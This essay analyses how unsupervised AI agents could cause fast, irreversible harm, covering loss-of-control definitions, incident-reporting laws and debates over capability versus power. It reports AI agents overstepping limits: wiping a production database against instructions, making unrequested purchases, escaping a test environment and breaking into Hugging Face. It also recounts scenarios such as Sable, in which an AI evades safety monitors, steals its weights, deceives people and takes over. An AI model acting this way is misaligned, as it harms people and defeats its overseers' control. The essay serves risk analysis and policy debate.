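# How an unsupervised AI system could cause rapid, irreversible harm

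## What makes harm by an AI system fast and hard to reverse

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It runs a command, sends a message or edits a file, then checks the result and picks the next step. Autonomous operation means that the agent takes many such steps in a row without a person approving each one. Most of these runs either complete the task or botch it, but a few could cause irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo or that would cost too much or take too long to repair.

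Researchers disagree about what would make rapid, irreversible harm by an AI system likely. Some focus on the system's capabilities. Others think capabilities matter little until the system has money, trust or political authority behind it, and still others emphasize the access that people grant it. This is hard to settle in general terms, so it helps to trace the causal chain from an AI system's actions to a specific harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) criticized writers on AI catastrophe for mostly skipping this work, and charted six commonly discussed risks step by step, from a hazard through an event to its consequences.

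### The basic terms

An agent whose job is to free up space on a company's servers has the capability to delete files if it could do so given the tools and the opportunity. Its connection to the servers is an affordance, meaning a resource or opportunity for acting on the world. Its account's right to delete files is a permission. An agent with a read-only account may have both the capability and the connection and still be unable to delete anything, unless it finds a way around the restriction. These distinctions follow Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They based their framework for reducing risk on deployment context, affordances and permissions.

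Power is the broader ability to change one's environment, including through other people's cooperation. An agent that cannot delete files itself but persuades an administrator to delete them has exercised power. It has also used social capital, meaning the trust, reputation and relationships that lead others to cooperate.

Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts, set a higher bar by requiring that there be "no clear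 path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues objected that this left it unclear whether a very expensive recovery would count. The 2026 edition settled this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

### Three ways AI can figure in a disaster

A person may use AI to do harm, an AI system may do harm that nobody wanted, or people may hand over one decision after another until they cannot easily take them back, without any single event that looks like an accident. The risk chapters of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divide risks in nearly the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks.

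Rapid damage by an unsupervised system is a kind of unwanted harm, which Stix and colleagues attribute to misalignment or malfunction. A misaligned system pursues goals other than those people intended. A malfunction could cause a disaster even if researchers completely solved misalignment.

In practice these cases overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both the passive ceding of control and the active undermining of it as loss of control, and adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than in an instant, which is a serious objection to focusing on sudden events. That judgment may well be right, but a gradual handover also makes sudden accidents worse. If a company has spent two years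 widening an agent's permissions, the agent can do more damage in a single afternoon.

### Why speed matters

A simple formula shows how speed turns into lasting damage:

Permanent loss = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to stop) × share that cannot be restored

In an invented example, a storage agent misreads its instructions and starts deleting the wrong files at 500 per second. Staff notice after 2 minutes and take another 3 to shut it down, by which time it has deleted 150,000 files. The company has backups of 98% of them, so the other 3,000 are permanently lost. A careless employee deleting one file per second for the same five minutes would have deleted 300 files, with about 6 permanently lost.

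In this example, the agent's permission to delete backups matters more than any plausible improvement in reaction time. If staff notice after one minute instead of two, the permanent loss falls from 3,000 files to 2,400. If the backups cover 99% of files instead of 98%, it falls to 1,500. But if the agent's account can delete the backups and the agent does so, the share of files that nobody can restore rises from 2% to 100%, and the permanent loss is 150,000 files.

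The formula assumes a steady rate, which is wrong for anything that copies itself. If a program doubles its number of copies every minute, one copy becomes 32 after five minutes and 1,024 after ten. Doubling the response time from five minutes to ten would therefore multiply the copies by 32, although it would only double the loss of files. The formula also fits badly when a single act does all the damage, because the damage is complete before anyone detects it.

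"Time to stop" also covers two tasks, preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and interrupting any process that its earlier actions started. For example, switching off the system does not stop a power failure that is already spreading from one region to the next.

### Kinds of irreversibility

Deaths are the clearest case of irreversible harm. Only slowing the rate of deaths or responding faster can reduce the toll.

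Whether destroyed information can be recovered depends largely on whether another copy exists somewhere the system could not reach. The same deletion may therefore be anything from a nuisance to the end of an organisation, and its severity cannot be judged from the agent's behaviour. Sometimes the information could be reconstructed by repeating the research or re-entering the records, but this would be so expensive that nobody will do it.

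Harm can also be hard to reverse when an AI system releases something that copies itself, such as malicious software or an infectious disease. People can destroy any particular copy, but they can eliminate every copy only if they find and remove them faster than new ones appear. Containment may be easy at first but impossible a month later.

Loss of political control is the hardest kind of harm to measure. After other disasters, courts, governments and emergency services remain in place to organise the repair, but here the institutions that would reverse the damage have lost the authority to act. The loss can be permanent even if nobody dies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that scenarios in which control is impossible to regain would not always end in extinction, and could instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely.

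### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to bring some order to these possibilities with a scale. They place events along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. From these they derive three categories:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after receiving explicit instructions to change nothing. Another is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
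- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people eventually pull the systems offline and recover slowly.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximum severity and permanence, above all human extinction.

The group reviewed 130 works to see what other researchers meant by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of the 40 described an outcome concretely enough for the group to estimate its cost. Four of those ended in human extinction, two involved disrupted infrastructure, two involved engineered pandemics, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The group classified the four extinction scenarios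 as strict loss of control, the other eight as bounded, and none as deviation.

Money did the sorting. For the line between deviation and bounded loss of control, Stix and colleagues borrowed a figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They set the top of the scale at $550 trillion and converted dollars into points:

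Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in cost adds only about 7 points. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

Economic cost is a reasonable proxy for severity, since disasters that hurt more people usually cost more. Stix and colleagues support this with research on blackouts, pandemics and wars. Cost is a much weaker proxy for persistence. The 12 scenarios included too little detail about how long the harm would last, so the group used the same dollar estimate for both axes of their chart, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Every scenario therefore gets the same score for severity and persistence. Because this method assumes that severe events are persistent, the chart cannot be used to test whether they tend to be.

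Persistence also differs from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, and they expressly exclude standing the fallen ones back up. Their axis covers the time to stop in the formula above but omits the share that nobody can restore. An agent that destroys the only copy of an archive in four seconds and then halts would score low on persistence, even though the archive is gone. If the archive had little market value, the event would count as a deviation.

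The selection of scenarios also skews the chart. The group admits that extinction is easy to quantify, which helps explain why it makes up a third of the sample. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it was too uncertain, so the sample includes little about lost political control. They also infer from the chart's empty bottom corner that "loss of control" does not describe anything AI has done so far. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone writes a detailed scenario about a wiped database. The three categories are useful as vocabulary, but the plotted positions reflect what researchers had chosen to write about by 2025 more than which outcomes are likely.

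### What the law counts as serious

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, committed by the model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

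New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and both recognise four kinds:

| Incident | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
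| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must fall outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour |

If a developer has lost control of a model, one injury is enough to require a report. The 50-person figure is therefore not the general threshold for reporting, although *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) presents it that way. Neither law defines "loss of control" in its list of definitions, so the statutes leave the disagreement that Stix and colleagues describe unresolved.

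California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). In both states, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Critics complain that these rules let serious incidents go unreported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the July 2026 intrusion in which agents built on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could have required a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that every element of that category was open to dispute: whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means, whether the test was designed to provoke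 what happened, and whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Their more basic objection is that a developer often cannot answer such questions without the investigation that a report is meant to start.

California's own officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Brandon Pho reported for the news site Mission Local. The office argued that the legislature never meant the law to cover every security breach at an AI company. Many trivial reports would indeed help nobody, but there is still a case for reporting the few incidents in which a model acts outside its developer's control. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB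 53 after the hack*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The RAISE Act was worded more broadly when New York's legislature first passed it. That version, preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, set a higher threshold for mass harm, at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damages. But it also counted a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm, even if no one had been hurt. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said that version would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill proposed in July 2026, would go further by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control, according to *Congress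 moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

For now, most of what outsiders know about such events comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Even mandatory reports go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta described incidents of their own, and Reuters then linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

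## The case that capability drives the danger

According to the capability view, an AI system is dangerous mainly because it is good at achieving things, since a skilled enough system can acquire whatever else it lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early statement of this view in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*.

Yudkowsky argued that an outside observer judging early humans by their bodies would never have predicted steel, genetic engineering or nuclear weapons. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. He also argued that charisma, guns and money, which people often say success requires in addition to intelligence, are themselves products of brains. Humans invented money, for example, and it works because they go on believing in it.

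The example shows that intelligence can eventually produce such things, but it took a whole species many generations, each inheriting the tools of the last. A lone genius on the savanna would not have built a rocket in one lifetime. Later versions of the argument therefore have to explain how an AI system could do something comparable in months or years.

### From skill to control

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument, and similar ones by other writers, can be set out as four premises:

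1. An AI system becomes highly skilled at hacking, science, planning and persuasion.
2. The system is cheap to copy and runs fast.
3. Skill is enough to gain money, helpers and access.
4. The system gains them faster than people respond.

If all four hold, a system that tried to harm people could succeed almost regardless of what it started with. Whether any system would try is a separate question.

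The premise about skill requires a system to be good at many kinds of task. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at running a long project would not accomplish much, and current models are uneven in this way. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. That month the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

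Copying is the best supported of the four. Training a new human adult takes decades, but a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a free computer. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the copies could use the industry people have already built instead of building their own.

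*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* supports the third premise by arguing that an AI system could get help in ordinary ways, by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. It compares such a system to a crime boss running an empire from prison. It also notes that when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model had only flattered them and had not been trying to recruit anyone. Users risk almost nothing by complaining to a company, so their demands are weak evidence of what they would do for an AI system at real personal risk.

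*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, cites Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing as counterexamples. They helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none gained much political power. Their ideas needed uranium plants and intercepted messages that only governments could provide, and less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. A defender of the capability argument could answer that these scientists were not trying to take over. Still, the example shows that people who supply ideas do not automatically control the results.

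The weakest premise is that the AI system would finish before people respond. This depends on the defenders as much as on the system, and the defenders will have AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that developers cannot predict a new system's specific abilities before running it, and so might cross a dangerous threshold without knowing. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that the system would then outpace the defenders. However, even a slow system could still finish before people respond if nobody notices what it is doing.

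### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Most early versions of the argument assumed a superhuman mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, strategy and manipulating people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this assumption unnecessary. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he considered AI systems that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but nothing more, and argued that the danger would come from their number.

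The calculation relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train one system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

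The answer depends entirely on the ratio between the computation needed to train the system and the computation needed to run it. Karnofsky's figure for running it was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the number to about 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions, including more computation for training, would raise the total. To perform 10³⁰ operations in a year, a data centre would need about three times the world's entire computing power in 2023, as the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated it that year.

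Newer estimates start from real hardware. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), Epoch AI divided the text that OpenAI's models could process in a day by the amount equivalent to a day of human work. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" (90% range 400,000 to 300 million), but only for tasks that AI could already do. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. The numbers differ partly because one measures human-equivalent work and the other counts running programs.

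In October 2026 Epoch AI published *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. Karnofsky's figure was therefore roughly right for the whole industry, but he meant it to describe what a single developer could run.

Running many copies of an AI system also does not guarantee proportionally more progress. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results may hold back even millions of automated researchers.

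Karnofsky argues that people could not stop the AI systems just by switching off the servers, because the systems would first secure some that people would not switch off. To do this, they might recruit human allies to rent property, deceive the company that runs them, or make a deal with a government. Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters", which could be small and hard to identify because on paper it would belong to people. Restricting the number of AI systems would not remove the danger either, because one that escaped could copy itself onto rented computers.

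All this assumes that the AI systems cooperate with each other against people. Karnofsky acknowledges this and asks readers to suppose, for the sake of argument, that people have somehow built systems that do. If they did, competition between companies or countries would offer little protection, because most of the AI systems that people turned to for help would be working against them. Understanding AI instead expects competition to protect people. Rival laboratories would have similar models within months, developers could give copies different goals, and a rogue system would face "humans advised by the second-best AI". In that case, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be a manageable problem rather than an overwhelming force.

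### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to Sable, a fictional AI system built by a company named Galvanic. The table is based on the chapter summaries in SuperSummary's guide to the book.

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve hard mathematics problems | People's cooperation |
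| Sable's reasoning changes so much that safety monitors stop recognizing it, and Sable influences its own further training | Skill, and engineers who are pleased with the results |
| Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers | People's cooperation |
| Copies of Sable steal the model's weights and acquire 2,000 processors | Skill |
| Over two months, copies of a smaller model that Sable has secretly replaced earn money, run scams and befriend isolated people | Skill, and people who do not know whom they are helping |
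| Sable sabotages rival developers and gets access to biology laboratories | Skill, and bribed or deceived researchers |
| A virus that Sable designed escapes from a laboratory, and a tenth of humanity dies within six months | Skill, and a series of human mistakes |
| Survivors devote the world's AI chips to Sable's medical advice and let robots replace dead workers | People's cooperation, under duress |
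| Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself, becomes superintelligent and brings about human extinction | Skill |

Only the theft and the final step depend on skill alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that most of the cooperation also came from skill, since Sable tricks or pays the people who help it. That is a fair reply for the researchers and the lonely users, but it doesn't explain the first run or the commercial release, which Galvanic provides for its own reasons before Sable has done anything to obtain them.

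Superintelligence also arrives surprisingly late. Sable cannot safely improve itself for the first three years, because it does not understand its own workings well enough to keep its goals intact. By the time it can, the pandemic has killed much of humanity and machines run a large part of the economy.

Unlike today's models, Sable thinks in strings of numbers instead of words and works as a single mind across all its processors. Its overnight run produces over a trillion units of thought. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its retelling quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think them all if each were worth one English word. For its video retelling, AI in Context replaced both abilities with something closer to current technology, many separate copies that reason in words, and found that the plot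 still worked, though that doesn't make the plot likely.

### Steinhardt's scenarios, three years on

Steinhardt published four shorter scenarios in 2023. All of them feature an imagined model from 2030, and they divide between skill and cooperation as follows:

- A user pushes a model to collect information for weeks on end (cooperation). The model breaks into computers to run thousands of copies of itself, then disrupts power and communications so that nobody can shut it down (skill).
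- Competing companies hand their business decisions to AI systems and reward ruthlessness, while households buy hundreds of millions of cheap robots (cooperation). One system has hidden weapons in the robots and uses them to eliminate its competitors (skill).
- A government trains a model to copy itself for a cyberattack on a single target (cooperation). Some copies lose the restriction, spread around the world, and take over every new device that people build to replace the old ones (skill).
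- Terrorists steal a biology model and spend two years making a virus with its help. The model contributes skill, but people supply the intention and the labour from start to finish.

Steinhardt gave each scenario a 3% to 20% chance of being possible in some similar form, and thought the ruthless companies and the runaway cyberattack were the most plausible. In both of these, people give the AI system much of what it needs. Steinhardt was not sure that humanity would lose in the first scenario, which depends most on skill.

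Several of the imagined model's seven abilities now exist. Current models produce text at well over five times the speed of human thought, which was Steinhardt's threshold, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run more copies. Models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also good enough at hacking that agents have broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models, with some help from specialised models, could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. This is a large step towards the superhuman protein design that Steinhardt assumed.

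The remaining three are less advanced. Developers can retrain the model that all the copies share, but that is slower and clumsier than copies continuously pooling what they learn. Superhuman persuasion is hard to demonstrate, because winning an argument in an experiment is much easier than getting someone to take a serious risk. The models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard in November do not yet have human-level planning and judgement in every area. The missing abilities matter most for long campaigns like Sable's, in which a system has to manage thousands of people for months without a serious mistake.

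### The chess argument

Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction, and only if the race to build superintelligence continues. They compare the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. You cannot say which moves it will make, but "that you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", as SuperSummary quotes them. Anyone who could predict every move would be as good as Stockfish. On this view, demanding a detailed route to catastrophe means asking a weaker player to think like a stronger one, and finding a flaw in one route proves very little.

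The logic is sound for chess, but Understanding AI doubts that it applies to a rogue AI system. Chess players see the whole board, follow simple rules and start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI system would start with far less than governments and large companies have. A closer comparison would be a game in which Stockfish begins without most of its pieces. It might still win, depending on how many pieces were missing and how much stronger it was than its opponent. A person can also match a chess program by running another copy of it, if the copy can be trusted.

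Analysts can learn something about a superior opponent without predicting its moves. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, specifying the number and ability of AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to build it. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build it in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems could not, the exercise would at least make the disagreement more precise. Epoch AI found only one public example of such work, a study of how quickly robots could expand solar power, although RAND has analysed some routes to extinction in a similar spirit.

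Steinhardt's experience suggests that the details of each route to catastrophe matter. Steinhardt looked more closely at hacking and biological weapons, found both harder than expected, and moderately lowered his estimate of the probability of catastrophe through them.

### Experiments, materials and waiting

The most common practical objection is that thinking is only part of getting things done. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss it in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, using a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries. The whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

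Overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ speedup of that share)

If 90% of a research project is thinking and 10% is waiting for experiments, an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than the human researchers would finish it about ten times sooner. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that, because the experiments would still take just as long.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but deny that the waiting time is fixed. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with many quick ones, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They point out that Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before the eclipse measurements of 1919. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million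 under budget.

The genome example gives this case little support. Some of the world's best scientists worked on the bottlenecks for over a decade and saved 13% of the time and 10% of the money. The methods improved dramatically towards the end, but those improvements took years to develop. Relativity is a more impressive example, but a law of physics that fits on one line is unusually well suited to discovery by pure thought.

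According to Understanding AI, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence "wouldn’t take a week" to crack the secrets of DNA. Understanding AI finds this hard to reconcile with their argument that developers cannot predict what an AI system will be like, because they grow it instead of designing it. Organisms are also grown, and perhaps no amount of intelligence can replace testing them. Two biologists whom Steinhardt consulted about the terrorist scenario similarly said that even a system with an excellent grasp of biology might struggle to design the virus without repeated trials on people. They leaned towards thinking that exact plan was infeasible, but thought other routes to a very deadly virus were more likely to work.

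A similar dispute arises in AI research, because AI systems that improve AI must run experiments on scarce computers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that cleverer research can substitute for a lot of computing power, and that there is a good chance the shortage would not slow progress until a late stage. If so, the bottlenecks would do little to stop a system from becoming highly skilled, even if they delayed its use of those skills.

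How quickly an AI system could do damage depends on the kind of harm. A new weapon may need laboratories, materials and months of failed attempts, which give people time to notice. Software is quick to test and change, so an AI system attacking computers would face far fewer delays. In slower projects, the system must be good at science and also stay hidden for as long as the work takes. In the Sable scenario, the AI goes undetected for years, through a theft, a series of frauds and the sabotage of several companies, and the scenario fails if one investigator works out what is happening early on.

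## The case that money, trust and political authority drive the danger

A highly skilled AI system might still have no money to hire people, no reputation that would lead strangers to trust it, and no political authority to command soldiers. Some writers think such a system would do limited harm, and that the danger grows as companies and governments let AI systems use their own money, reputation and authority.

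### Patel on Stalin, Trump and the steam engine

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals in many different areas. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel realised that nobody had ever been more intelligent than Stalin by that standard. The definition equates intelligence with power, which makes it trivially true that a superintelligent AI system would be powerful.

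If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, Patel argues that it has surprisingly little to do with power. Physicists do not run the world, and height may predict extreme power better than abstract reasoning does. Companies mostly improve AI systems by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and great programmers rarely become presidents. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but sees no strong link between this kind of training and those traits.

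Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of power because they reward clever strategy above all, and a Go player doesn't need to win anyone's loyalty.

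Intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Patel attributes this to the way intelligence benefits other people, since smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects that "automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", and does not expect a single AI system to outthink everyone.

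The national figures deserve some caution, because wealth also raises test scores through better schooling and nutrition. But Trevithick's story, which doesn't depend on those figures, shows that an inventor can transform a country and see almost none of the benefit, because the money and power go to the people who own the factories and command the navy.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on keeping capable systems weak

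In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare early humans with modern ones, as Yudkowsky does. He credits the brain for human power, but they note that the biological differences are small and that modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The brain has stayed much the same while human power has grown enormously, so it can't explain that growth by itself. It clearly matters, though, since chimpanzees have had just as long to invent steel and haven't done so.

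Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that debates about AI should drop the word "intelligence", which nobody can measure on a single scale across species, and focus on power instead. They separate two steps toward disaster, in which capable systems first become powerful and then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from becoming powerful. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect capable systems to become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving those systems good goals.

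*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, gives a reason to think this is feasible. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A system that rewrites its own code overnight still has no right to sign the company's cheques. Kapoor argued similarly on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

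They also doubt that AI systems will be much more capable than people who use AI at most tasks. The exceptions are chess and similar tasks, where speed matters so much that a person can hardly do better than accept the program's move. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

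Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they never meant unaided people and that better AI will also help human forecasters. This is a fair answer as long as people can trust the AI system that helps them and still add something to its work, though in chess people no longer add anything.

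Their view could still hold if they are wrong about forecasting. A system could make money by betting on elections if it predicted them better than anyone else, but that would not put it in office. Being wrong about persuasion would weaken their view more, because a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people into giving it money, trust and political authority.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, objects that the essay likens AI to past technologies because its effects are gradual, when they may be gradual only at first. This objection works better against the essay's economic forecasts than against its safety argument. According to the guide, the safety argument rests mainly on the claim that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that doing so needs no scientific breakthrough. The critique rejects this claim too.

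Narayanan continued to make this case in 2026, including in an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*, but the position has softened in one respect. The 2025 guide said that its reasoning would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave self-improvement as an example. Narayanan still denied that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

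### Where the danger should appear

If power matters more than skill, the same model should be far more dangerous in some places than in others. Suppose one copy runs on a rented server with nobody working for it, while another advises a finance ministry whose officials follow its recommendations without checking them. A bad mistake may only waste some computing time on the server, but the same mistake at the ministry could leave millions of people without their pensions for a month. The ministry's copy wouldn't need access to the payment system, because the officials would enter the instructions themselves.

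Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar case. They generally expect careless companies to go out of business, but admit that this is little comfort if a company is large enough for its failure to bring down civilisation. For example, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They see this as a reason to prevent any one company from becoming so powerful.

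The view is weaker when the harm needs nobody's cooperation. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. They think suppliers and laboratories could still refuse to help with a biological attack, but warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk from cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no money or standing of their own.

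Much therefore depends on how carefully institutions grant authority. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic, because an AI system normally has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

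Requiring a good track record before giving a system authority would catch clumsy systems, but not one that behaved well in order to gain that authority. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Those methods may be enough, but their argument still depends on solving part of the alignment problem.

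Competition could also push companies to hand over authority to AI too early. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence against this. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But their example covers only four companies, including Tesla, and a car crash is unusually easy to blame on the manufacturer. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators acted slowly. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces could give AI systems more authority than almost any other organisation could.

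### What human leaders reveal about AI

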